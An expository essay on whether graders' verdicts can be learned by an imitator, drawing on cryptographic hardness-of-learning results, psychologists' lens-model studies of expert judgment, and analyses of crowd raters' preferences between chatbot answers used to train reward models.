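Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, used functions in which each output depends on a fixed number of secret bits. For example, suppose a reviewer has a secret table, the key, that marks each of n topics as liked or disliked. Every proposal lists k topics in order, and the reviewer reaches a verdict by applying a public rule to their k marks. If the lists are random and no efficient algorithm can distinguish the verdicts from coin tosses, the system is a local pseudorandom generator, an idea Goldreich introduced.

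One candidate rule takes the majority of *b* marks and reverses it if the parity of *a* other marks is odd. Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett conjectured that *n^s* such verdicts look random if *a* is at least 5*s* and *b* is above 36*s*. For *n*² verdicts, the smallest such rule uses 10 marks for the parity and 73 for the majority, so each proposal lists 83 topics. Most of Daniely and Vardi's results need only the weaker assumption that, for every *s*, some rule with a constant *k* keeps the observer's advantage to at most 1/3.

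In this proof, the observer again trains a learner and tests it on fresh items. It now has only an archive of lists with verdicts instead of a box, so it trains the learner on one part of the archive and tests it on the rest. To present a list to the learner, the observer writes k blocks of n bits, each with a single 0 at the position of its topic. A checklist can then test whether the reviewer likes the first topic by requiring a 1 at the position of every disliked topic in the first block. One checklist can test a pattern of k marks in this way, so at most 2^k checklists reproduce the reviewer's rule, and a proposal passes if it satisfies any of them.

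A rule made of any fixed number of alternative checklists can be learned in polynomial time. Daniely and Vardi's theorem implies that this is no longer true if the number of checklists grows with n, however slowly. But the theorem gives no reason to expect such rules to be hard to learn at realistic sizes. The rule with 83 topics corresponds to about 5 × 10^24 checklists, far more than the five a teacher might use.

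Queries also defeat the construction. The imitator takes one proposal and replaces a topic in the parity part with each of the other topics in turn. The verdict changes exactly when the two topics have different marks, so roughly n queries reveal the whole table, except for which mark means "liked" and which means "disliked".

Under the same assumption, Daniely and Vardi proved that when the inputs are uniformly random bits, no efficient learner can beat guessing by any fixed margin on every depth-3 circuit, or by even a polynomially small margin on every finite automaton. The automata result settled a question that Leonard Pitt had posed in 1989. Automata are easy to learn, however, if the learner can make the right queries instead of relying on random examples.

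They also considered a grader who computes k different weighted scores and passes an item only if every score is high enough. If the Applebaum–Lovett conjecture is right, learning such rules to within 10% error takes time of order at least n^(k/11), which is n² for 22 scores. The bound matters to theorists because it grows with k, but with two or three scores it is less than the time needed to read one item, so it is almost uninformative about such graders.

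### Hardness without noise in a two-layer network

The functions in Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, look more like grading. Each feature has a whole-number value from 0 to q − 1 and a secret weight. The grader adds up the weighted values, divides the total by q, keeps the remainder, and rounds it to one of p evenly spaced grades:

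grade = round((p/q) · (w · x mod q)).

Recovering this rule, or even telling its grades from random ones, is the problem of learning with rounding. The remainder step and the rounding together seem to make the problem hard. Without the remainder step, the rule is an ordinary weighted score with coarse grades, which is easy to learn. If the grades weren't rounded, each would give an exact equation in the weights, and elimination would solve the system. Rounding hides information much as random mistakes do in noisy parity, but the same item always gets the same grade.

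A network with one hidden layer can compute this rule, because a weighted sum takes only a limited number of values and one layer can look up the grade for each. Chen and colleagues wanted a result for inputs drawn from a normal distribution, so they divided the number line into q intervals of equal probability and treated each input as the number of its interval. A standard network computes a continuous function and can't jump at the boundaries between intervals, so the construction suppresses the output near them. Daniely and Vardi had used this technique to prove hardness for three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduced the number to two.

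Their theorem covers random examples and assumes that learning with rounding is hard even for programs that run somewhat longer than polynomial time. A better-studied problem, learning with errors, adds random errors instead of rounding. For moduli of the size they need, nobody has derived the hardness of learning with rounding from that of learning with errors without limiting the number of examples. They also proved that networks of some larger constant depth are hard to imitate even with queries, if either learning with errors or the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem from public-key cryptography is hard. An efficient query algorithm exists for networks with one hidden layer, and the question is open for the depths in between.

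| Result | Hard functions | Assumed to be hard | Items | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearns and Valiant | formulas, automata, constant-depth majority circuits | RSA, factoring or recognizing squares mod N | encoded ciphertexts | examples |
| Angluin and Kharitonov | formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits | the same | encoded ciphertexts | queries |
| Kharitonov | constant-depth AND/OR/NOT circuits | factoring, in subexponential time | uniform bits | queries |
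| Naor and Reingold | depth-5 majority circuits | factoring | uniform bits | queries |
| Daniely and Vardi | a growing number of alternative checklists | breaking local generators | encoded random lists | examples |
| Daniely and Vardi | depth-3 circuits, automata | the same | uniform bits | examples |
| Chen and colleagues | networks with two hidden layers | learning with rounding | normal distribution | examples |
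| Chen and colleagues | constant-depth networks | learning with errors, or Diffie–Hellman | normal distribution | queries |

Hardness results for the simplest circuits tend to rest on the newest assumptions, which can turn out to be false. In 2014 Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proved several hardness results from a strong assumption about random systems of constraints. According to Servedio, Sarah Allen and colleagues soon showed that the assumption was false. Researchers later proved many of the same results from weaker assumptions, including the one about local generators.

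### Two arguments from what graders can compute

A person with pencil and paper can work through five levels of majority votes, a language-model judge has far more than two hidden layers, and a test program can run any procedure. So the class of possible graders contains every function in the table, which might suggest that grading is unlearnable.

The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The theorems rule out a learner that succeeds on every function in the class, or on one whose key is chosen at random. The class also contains every checklist and weighted score, and an imitator that learned only those might be able to imitate every grader anyone employs. Servedio introduces the learning model with a child who learns to recognize dogs from an adult's labels in a picture book. The argument would wrongly imply that the child can't learn this, because the adult could compute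 a pseudorandom function given enough paper.

Earlier work by Daniely and Vardi supports a better version of the argument, one about typical members of a class rather than rare exceptions. They showed that two-layer networks are hard to learn even when their weights come from a natural random distribution, assuming that random logical formulas are hard to refute. But the theorem applies to a distribution of items chosen in the proof, and a language-model judge gets its weights from training, not from a random draw. To apply the result to a real judge, someone would have to show that its trained weights and usual items have the properties used in the proof.

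A grader may be simple and still be hard to learn. A rubric may fit on one page, and a reader may spend only a minute on each item, but the rule for learning with rounding would also fit on a page, and it uses only multiplication, addition, a remainder and rounding. Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson proposed ciphers in which each deciphered bit depends on only about log n of the n input bits. If those ciphers are secure, some graders who ignore nearly everything in an item are still hard to learn as n grows.

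Some specific kinds of simplicity help make a rule learnable, though being short or quick to compute is not enough. A single weighted score with a threshold is learnable. So is a rule with a few relevant features if it is monotone, meaning that adding a merit never turns a pass into a fail. Servedio explains that in a monotone rule, under uniform inputs, each relevant feature correlates with the verdict on its own, which makes the relevant features easy to find. Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer showed that an efficient learner can gain an advantage of order log n/√n on any monotone rule under uniform inputs, however many features it uses. Parity and remainders both break monotonicity, since one more flaw can turn a fail into a pass. Someone arguing that a grader is easy to imitate should therefore look for monotonicity or additivity, not just a short rubric.

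### Five marks of a hard function

The hard functions suggest five properties to look for in a real grader:

1. No simple correlate: no feature, or easily found combination of features, predicts the verdict better than guessing.
2. Low noise stability: small random changes to the item often reverse the verdict.
3. A secret key: the rule depends on random information that the imitator lacks and cannot guess.
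4. Inputs from the distribution in the proof: the items that the grader sees are like those for which the theorem holds.
5. Repeatable verdicts: the grader gives the same item the same verdict again.

An imitator can beat guessing if it can find a simple correlate of the verdict. Any claim that it can't beat guessing therefore requires that no simple correlate be detectable from the amount of data it has. In a local generator, the table rarely has exactly as many liked as disliked topics, so each listed topic is very slightly correlated with the verdict. Taking the parity of more marks shrinks these correlations, and the conjecture requires enough marks to keep them undetectable in n^s examples.

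A secret key is necessary too, since a single known rule is never hard to learn. Nobody has to choose the key deliberately, but it must have too many possible values to search. Thirty unknown bits are too few, because they allow only about a billion rules and a laptop can test them all.

A grader's verdicts need to be only partly repeatable, but a fixed rule must account for a substantial part of them. A grader who tosses a coin is unpredictable but follows no hidden rule. Noisy parity is hard to learn even when a tenth of its verdicts are random mistakes, because a fixed rule still determines the rest.

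Hard functions typically have very low noise stability, but a function can be hard with only moderate instability. If each of the 83 topics in a proposal has a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, the verdict stays the same about 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a parity of 20 features when each feature flips with the same probability. The low-degree algorithm does limit how stable a hard function can be. Because each verdict depends on only k topics, a version of that algorithm learns the reviewer's rule in time of order n^k, which is polynomial for any fixed k but infeasible when k is 83.

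Most of the theorems depend on the input distribution, though the hardness itself does not always depend on it. Secure pseudorandom functions are hard to learn on any source of items that rarely repeats, while parities can become easy to learn when flaws are rare. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) proved that the same type of network can be learnable or hard to learn, depending on its inputs. If the inputs lie on a surface that a moderate number of samples can cover, the network is learnable, because every new input is close to a labelled one. If they lie on a long curve that winds through exponentially many corners of the input space, learning is hard for statistical-query methods, even when the curve bends gently. They suggest that real data probably lies between these cases, where neither proof applies.

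Having all five marks does not prove that a function is hard to learn. A parity over many bits, with clean labels and uniform inputs, has all five, but Gaussian elimination can still learn it. The marks are more useful for ruling hardness out, especially when a grader's verdicts have an obvious correlate.

A correlate rules out hardness only for the part of the verdict that it predicts. If an imitator matches a grader on 90% of items, the other 10% could be verdict noise, a pattern that more examples would reveal, or a hard function. One of Daniely and Vardi's proofs shows that high accuracy can mislead. To get a result for independent random bits, they automatically pass every string that doesn't encode a list of topics. If each block has one 0 on average, a given block has exactly one about 37% of the time, so with five blocks only about 0.7% of items encode a list. An imitator that passes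 everything would then be right more than 99% of the time without learning anything about the reviewer's table. Boosting can't improve this imitator, because it has no advantage once the hard items become common.

Having the grader regrade the items that the imitator got wrong can show how much of the imitator's error comes from noise in the grader's verdicts. If the grader repeats those verdicts, the next step is to try more examples and a different learning method. Continued failure would be consistent with the grader computing a hard function, but wouldn't prove it.

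## Experts whose judgments a weighted sum predicts

Since the 1950s, psychologists have built models that imitate human experts, usually by describing each case with a few measured features, called cues, and fitting a weighted sum of the cues to the expert's judgments. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, describe a study by Hillel Einhorn in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, each described by nine cues. If a few weights are enough to predict such ratings, the ratings have a simple correlate, and at least the part of the expert's judgment that the weights predict is easy to learn.

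### The lens model equation

Most of this research uses the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It treats the judgment and the fact that the expert is trying to judge, called the criterion, as two separate functions of the same cues. For Einhorn's pathologists, the criterion was how many months the patient lived. The researcher fits one weighted sum of the cues to the judgments and another to the criterion. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

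r_a = G · R_e · R_s + C · √(1 − R_e²) · √(1 − R_s²).

Each symbol is a correlation:

- r_a, the judge's achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion.
- R_e is the correlation between the criterion and the weighted sum fitted to it, so it measures how predictable the world is from these cues.
- R_s is the correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum fitted to them. This is the judge's linear predictability.
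- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 if the judge weighs the cues in the same proportions as the best formula for the criterion.
- C is the correlation between what the two sums miss. It is positive if the judge picks up something about the criterion that a weighted sum of the cues leaves out.

An imitator has to predict the judge, not the criterion, so R_s is the relevant figure. The pathologists' ratings had about zero correlation with survival, but that would not have stopped an imitator from learning to predict them.

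Researchers often call R_s "consistency", which is misleading because a low R_s can come from noisy verdicts or from a repeatable rule that no weighted sum approximates. The teacher who rejects essays with an odd number of listed flaws may give the same verdict on every reading, yet her R_s is zero if the list has two or more flaws and every combination of them is equally likely.

### What the meta-analyses found

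Karelaia and Hogarth's working paper pools 259 task environments from 78 papers that appeared between 1954 and 2006. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 environments from 86 papers. In the working paper, an average of 19 people took part in each environment and made 88 judgments each. It gives these averages:

| Environments | R_s | C | Formula's accuracy (G · R_e) | Judge's accuracy (r_a) |
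|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Novices | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Researcher supplies the cue values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Judge has to find or infer the cues | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Laboratory | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Field | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| With practice trials | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
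| Without practice trials | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

An R_s of 0.80 means the weighted sum accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of the variance in the judgments. The median R_s was 0.83, and the lowest average in any environment was 0.29.

With the experts' averages, the non-linear term adds only about 0.06 to an achievement of 0.49. But a small C isn't evidence that the formula has captured the judge's whole rule. Many experimental papers did not report C, and Karelaia and Hogarth set it to zero in those cases. C also reflects only structure that helps to predict the criterion, so an expert with an elaborate but useless private rule would have a C of zero.

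Kaufmann and colleagues analyzed 49 tasks from 31 studies, excluding every study in which the judges received feedback or could learn during the task. R_s averaged 0.77 overall and 0.83 for experts. They then corrected these averages for verdict noise, mainly using retest reliability, the correlation between a judge's scores for the same cases on two occasions. Dividing R_s by the square root of this reliability estimates how well the formula predicts the repeatable part of the judgments. The corrected averages were 0.85 overall and 0.92 for experts.

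The correction is rough because Kaufmann and colleagues had no reliability figures for education, psychology and several other fields, so they assumed 0.90. For students making judgments about education, the corrected correlation came out above 1, which is impossible. A further adjustment for studies that may have gone unpublished gives an R_s of 0.66 overall and 0.90 for experts.

A formula fitted to a judge can also be more accurate than the judge, because it applies the judge's own weights consistently. Psychologists call replacing the judge with the formula "bootstrapping". They measure the gain as G · R_e − r_a, the formula's correlation with the true outcome minus the judge's. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that the formula did better in 42 of 52 tasks. That count seems to include ties, since the paper's list of results has 35 gains,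 11 losses and six differences that round to zero. The average gain in correlation was 0.07 overall, 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices.

The formula's reported gain over the judges, 0.23 after correcting for measurement error, is too high because it subtracts the judges' uncorrected accuracy of 0.39 from the formula's corrected accuracy of 0.62. Using the judges' corrected accuracy of 0.45 would give 0.17.

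The researchers also measured these gains on the same judgments they used to fit the weights, and Karelaia and Hogarth caution that only fresh cases give a real test. The same problem affects R_s. In one of the studies, 38 securities analysts each judged 30 companies described by ten cues. Fitting ten weights to 30 random numbers would typically produce a correlation of nearly 0.6. The usual statistical adjustment would reduce an observed R_s of 0.80 in such a study to about 0.67, but would barely change it in a study with 88 judgments and five cues.

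### Asking the judge twice

A formula's errors in predicting a judge's verdicts may come from noise in the verdicts or from structure that a better imitator might learn. Having the judge score the same cases again separates the two.

Suppose an admissions officer scores 400 applications, then scores them again a month later without looking at her first scores. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.80, which is her retest reliability. A weighted sum of grades, test results and work experience, fitted to half of the applications, also correlates at 0.80 with her scores on the other half. Each of her scores is then the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the formula's prediction, a departure from that prediction that she repeats on both readings, and noise that is new on each reading.

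| Part of the score | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Formula's prediction | 0.80² | 64% |
| Repeatable structure that the formula misses | 0.80 − 0.64 | 16% |
| Verdict noise | 1 − 0.80 | 20% |

The correlation between the two readings is already the share of the variance that repeats, because both readings contain noise. The formula's prediction contains no noise, so its correlation with her scores has to be squared to give a share of the variance. If her scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the repeatable departures from the formula have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 4.5.

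If the formula missed only noise, the residuals from the two readings (her scores minus the formula's predictions) would be uncorrelated. But their correlation is 16/(16 + 20), or 0.44.

The formula predicts her second scores as well as her own first scores do. If she admits the top half of the applicants and the scores are roughly normally distributed, either one matches her later decisions about 80% of the time. An imitator that knew her entire repeatable rule would match them about 85% of the time. So even if nobody could learn the missing 16%, that would lower the imitator's agreement with her by only about six percentage points.

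Few studies of real experts include the second reading. Kaufmann and colleagues take average retest reliabilities of 0.78 across fields and 0.73 in medicine from a review by Robert Ashton. Combining 0.78 with Karelaia and Hogarth's average R_s of 0.80 leaves 14% of the variance as missed structure. For medicine, combining 0.73 with the R_s of 0.81 that Kaufmann and colleagues found leaves about 7%. These estimates mix averages from different studies, and small changes in reliability change them a lot. With an R_s of 0.80, missed structure would be 6% of the variance at a reliability of 0.70 and 26% at 0.90. Ashton (2000) called knowledge of retest reliability "quite meager".

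If the second reading comes too soon, the judge may remember her first answers, and noise will look like structure. Her standards may also change over a long gap, which will make real structure look like noise. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* reports a study in which 33 students rated 50 hypothetical public utility plants twice, two weeks apart. The study calculated retest reliability for the ratings themselves, for the predictions of a fitted formula, and for predictions based on each student's own description of how they judged. Unlike a single reliability figure for the ratings, this design can also show whether a judge's weights change between readings.

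### What the missed structure may be

Repeatable structure may be easy to learn. Like the teacher who reacts to handwriting, the admissions officer may respond to something the formula leaves out, such as the tone of the recommendation letters, and her response would then be part of the 16%.

Karelaia and Hogarth's results suggest that unmeasured cues are common. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 when researchers supplied the values. Karelaia and Hogarth infer that judges in the first group were relying on information the researchers had left out. The experts' relatively high C of 0.17 may have the same explanation, though the experts may also have used the measured cues non-linearly.

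Ordinary non-linear rules can also leave a large remainder. Suppose an examiner passes a candidate only if two conditions hold, and that the conditions are independent and each holds half the time. The best weighted sum of the two conditions has a correlation of 0.82 with her verdicts. If she never makes a mistake, the sum misses a third of the variance, and all of that third is repeatable. Adding one term for the combination of the two conditions removes the whole remainder.

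A researcher can therefore give the imitator everything the judge saw, let it fit curves and combinations of cues, and check whether the residuals from the two readings become less correlated. If they do, the imitator has learned some of the missing structure. The researcher can also restrict the judge to a sheet that lists only the measured cues, so nothing else about the case can affect the scores.

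### Objections to the evidence

Researchers chose the cues in these studies, presumably ones they expected the judges to use. This doesn't weaken the evidence about imitation, because someone building an imitator can choose cues the same way. If the verdicts were a hard function of the case, no choice of cues like this would have produced a useful correlation.

A more serious problem is that a judge who sees only four numbers on a sheet can do little except weigh them. But judges who had to find their own cues were almost as predictable as those who were given the values, with an R_s of 0.79 against 0.81. The gap was larger in environments with more than three cues, at 0.75 against 0.83, but an R_s of 0.75 still means that the formula accounted for 56% of the variance. Judges in the field were slightly more predictable than those in the laboratory. Practice may also have taught some participants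 to add up cues, since 186 of the environments included practice trials. Without practice, the average R_s was 0.77, the same as Kaufmann and colleagues' uncorrected figure.

Linear formulas also fit many non-linear rules well, as the examiner with two conditions shows, so an R_s of 0.80 is weak evidence that experts add up cues in their heads. But imitating experts requires only matching their verdicts, not their method. A high R_s also limits how much the judgments can resemble a long parity. Suppose the admissions officer's cues were independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and the missing 16% came from a parity so long that random flips destroyed it completely. If each feature had a 5% chance of flipping, the repeatable part of her score would still have a correlation of 0.64 × 0.9/0.80, or 0.72, with its value before the flips. For a parity of 20 features, that correlation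 would be 0.12.

The objection that the tasks are small is harder to answer. In 159 of Karelaia and Hogarth's environments, people had only two or three cues, too few for computational hardness to matter, so those results show only that people use a few cues in a roughly linear way. The 97 environments with more cues are more relevant, and R_s averaged 0.81 in them. Karelaia and Hogarth also cite reports that experts use surprisingly little of the information available to them, which would make their rules learnable by simple methods. But a sheet of cues is far simpler than a long document. Preference data from chatbots are a better test of that case because they consist of verdicts on whole texts.

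The meta-analyses are good evidence about typical experts, but they cannot rule out exceptions because they rely on averages. One expert with a repeatable but strongly non-linear rule would hardly change the average for a group of 19. Few of the papers reported results for each judge, so Karelaia and Hogarth could not examine how much judges differed within an environment.

### Which rules people learn from examples

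Experts learn many of their rules from cases and feedback, so the kinds of rules that people can learn this way are a guide to the rules that experts are likely to have. The classic experiment is by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins, who published it in 1961. Participants sorted eight objects, defined by three yes-or-no features, into two groups of four. Apart from relabelling the features and groups, there are only six ways to divide the objects:

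- Type I depends on a single feature.
- Type II is a parity of two features, also called exclusive-or.
- Types III, IV and V each have at least one feature that correctly sorts six of the eight objects. Type IV is a majority vote of the three features.
- Type VI is the parity of all three features.

*Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks* (2024) reports that Type I was easiest for people, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same level, and finally Type VI. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994) repeated the experiment in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* and found the same order.

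Neither parity correlates with any single feature, so people who learned only from such correlations should have found Type II harder than the majority vote. *Pigeon category learning* (2019) notes that people do exceptionally well on Type II, and that researchers now treat this as a sign that people are looking for explicit rules.

The length of the rule explains much of the pattern. According to *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024), Jacob Feldman showed in 2000 that people find concepts harder to learn when their shortest logical formulas are longer. If only "and", "or" and "not" are allowed, features appear four times in the shortest formula for a parity of two features, five times for a majority vote of three, and ten times for a parity of three. Neural networks trained from scratch on such concepts show a similar bias toward simple rules, so a model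 that imitates people may struggle with some of the same rules they do.

Irrelevant features make learning even harder. Snoddy and Kurtz added one feature, with four possible values, that did not help predict the group. Participants still learned Type I quickly, but most made little progress on Type IV, the majority vote, even after extended training. Real cases have many more irrelevant features.

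An expert is therefore unlikely to have learned a long parity from experience. Experts may well learn exclusive-or rules on two features, and these could account for some of the structure that weighted sums miss. But parities that short are easy for an imitator to learn. The experiments cover only rules that people must discover from examples. Someone told the Type VI rule can apply it immediately by counting.

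## Crowd raters choosing between chatbot answers

A crowd rater who compares two chatbot answers judges whole texts, not a short list of cues. Companies collect many of these choices and use them to train a reward model, a language model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the reward model is trained to imitate raters, its accuracy shows how predictable ordinary raters are.

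In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this predictability comes from a few features a person can name.

### From two texts to a few features

The method starts with an embedding of each answer, a list of 1,536 numbers that a language model assigns so that similar texts get similar lists. Subtracting one embedding from the other gives a description of how the answers differ, but the individual numbers have no plain meaning.

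A sparse autoencoder makes the description readable. This small network converts the 1,536 numbers into 32 features and is trained to rebuild the original numbers from them. It can use only about four features per pair on average, and the rest are zero. The network can rebuild the numbers well under this limit only if each feature captures a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive value means answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means B does. This step doesn't use the raters' choices.

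To name a feature, a language model read five pairs for which the feature had large values and proposed a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then labeled 300 other pairs using only the description. The researchers kept a feature if these labels correlated significantly with its values, and about 20 of the 32 features passed on average.

Finally, a logistic regression predicts the rater's choice from the features z₁ to z₃₂:

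Pr(rater prefers A) = σ(α + β₁z₁ + … + β₃₂z₃₂),

where σ converts any sum into a probability between 0 and 1. This is close to the psychologists' weighted sum, except that a program found the cues.

### What the raters liked

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets:

- LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots
- Community Alignment, with raters in five countries
- HH-RLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness
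- PRISM, which concentrates on values and contentious topics
- Reddit comments, compared by their votes
- PKU-SafeRLHF, which concentrates on safety
- the preference data for the Tulu 3 language models

They estimated each feature's effect on the win rate, the chance that raters choose an answer, while holding length differences constant. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. On Community Alignment, writing in prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points. The effects also vary between datasets. Flippant jokes raise the win rate on Reddit and LMArena but lower it on HH-RLHF, so a model trained to imitate one group of raters may mispredict another group's choices.

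These are correlations, and some would mislead an imitator on new questions. On Community Alignment, answers that emphasized sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. This was probably because the subject was irrelevant to most of the questions. One person asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting clothes to protect the environment. An imitator that learned to penalize the topic could be wrong when someone asks for environmental advice.

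The features seem related to the raters' reasons. Some Community Alignment raters explained their choices in writing, and 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that pair of answers. Only 33% matched any of four inactive features picked at random.

### How well the features predict choices

The study measures prediction by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the model gives A a higher score in a random pair where the rater chose A than in a random pair where the rater chose B, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC differs from accuracy, so a reward model with an AUC of 0.769 on Community Alignment picked the rater's choice 68.6% of the time.

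For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a reward model with three billion parameters on each dataset, and also fitted a logistic regression to the full embedding differences. They give results for five of the datasets:

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
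| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Mean | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The last column shows the features' gain over 0.5 as a share of the reward model's gain. The 67% is the average of the five shares. Dividing the mean gains instead, 0.172 by 0.266, gives 65%. The features' share of the full embeddings' gain, averaged the same way as the 67%, is 84%. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that five to ten features account for much of what embeddings can predict.

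On HH-RLHF, however, the features recover less than a third of the reward model's gain, and the full embeddings recover only about half. This is partly because the embeddings describe the answers without the question. Adding terms for how the question and answers interact raised the embeddings' AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. The reward model learned whatever else it uses from examples by ordinary training, so the difference between 0.672 and 0.766 is not evidence of hardness, and only what the reward model misses could be.

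### How much of the rest is noise

An AUC of 0.766 is 0.234 short of perfect prediction. Noise in the raters' verdicts must account for some of this gap, and having raters judge the same pairs twice, as in the retest studies of experts, would show how much. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates an answer twice. PRISM happens to contain some repeats. One of its raters scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a routine greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues selected such cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

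*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured how consistently people choose between chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

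A retest rate of 68% limits how well any imitator can predict a rater's choices. Suppose a rater has a favorite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Her choices on two readings agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, and an imitator that always predicted her favorite would have an AUC of 0.80. If she is instead certain about 36% of pairs and tosses a coin for the rest, her choices still agree 68% of the time and the best possible AUC is again about 0.80. If the strength of her preferences varies smoothly from pair to pair, the limit can reach about 0.85. If Movva and colleagues' raters were equally consistent, noise would account for between about two-thirds and seven-eighths of the 0.234.

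This estimate is weak because the sample is small and the task is different. With 75 comparisons, the true retest rate could be from 57% to 77%. At 77%, the limit would be around 0.9 and noise would explain only about half the gap. The count also includes changes from a preference to "about the same" as disagreements, which makes the raters look less consistent than they would be if they had to pick a winner.

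### Disagreement between raters

If an imitator doesn't know who is rating, differences between people have the same effect as noise. How much people agree depends heavily on the task:

- *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that raters agreed on 56% of pairs when judging which of two arguments was more persuasive.
- In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters who compared how AI agents handled private information agreed on 78%.
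- *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which agreement was about 63% when ties counted as a separate answer and 81% when they were left out.

Movva and colleagues also left out ties when predicting choices, so the 81% figure is the closer comparison. With that figure, the best possible AUC would be about 0.9 or a little higher, and noise and disagreement together would explain less than half of the gap. Given all the available figures, noise and disagreement could explain anything from a quarter of the gap to nearly all of it in these datasets. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) report in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that two of the datasets, HH-RLHF and PRISM, have only one rater per prompt, so agreement can't be calculated for them.

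Disagreement between raters is not always noise. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which at least three people judged each pair of answers, and found conflicting preferences in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. More than three-quarters of the conflicts in a sample involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. A rater who dislikes long answers may dislike them every time, so an imitator that is given the rater's identity can learn this. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment raters prefer paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. Fitting a weight for that one feature to each rater, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%.

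An imitator can match a majority vote more often than two individual raters agree with each other, because combining several votes cancels some of the noise. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority on 72% of pairs, although two raters agreed on only 56%. Less noisy labels may also explain why Reddit has the highest AUC in Movva and colleagues' study. Its labels come from many voters, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other.

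### Larger models and more data

Movva and colleagues found that a reward model with eight billion parameters did little better than their smaller one. On Community Alignment, their largest dataset, it predicted 68.7% of choices, against 68.6% for the smaller model. We would expect this if noise were the main obstacle, but one comparison between two fairly small models can't show that much larger ones would do no better.

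Training on the right kind of choices may matter more than size. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models predicted only 58.8% of participants' clear preferences. A logistic regression with 12 features, using a dataset of 291 pairs, predicted 72.8% when tested on people who were not in its training data. That is close to how consistent the participants were themselves, since they repeated their own clear preferences 74% of the time. Language models proposed the features from labelled examples and scored many of them, so the regression only had to learn their weights.

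More data help only if the answers differ in ways that matter to the rater. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed this with an artificial rater, a language model that always chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. They used its choices to train chatbots to express that value. When the candidate answers came from ordinary sampling, fine-tuning barely worked, because the answers rarely differed in that respect. When the answers were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned chatbots beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, so the preference was learnable.

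### The five marks

On questions of taste, crowd raters' choices clearly lack the first property of a hard function. The choices correlate with formatting, directness and refusals, and an imitator can find these correlations with standard methods.

Their noise stability is harder to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the harmfulness scores that the same person gave to two requests with the same meaning but different wording. On a 100-point scale, the two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version. Some of these differences are probably verdict noise, but no one scored the same wording twice, so we can't tell how many. Most scores changed little after a complete rewording, which suggests that they are far more stable than a long parity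 would be.

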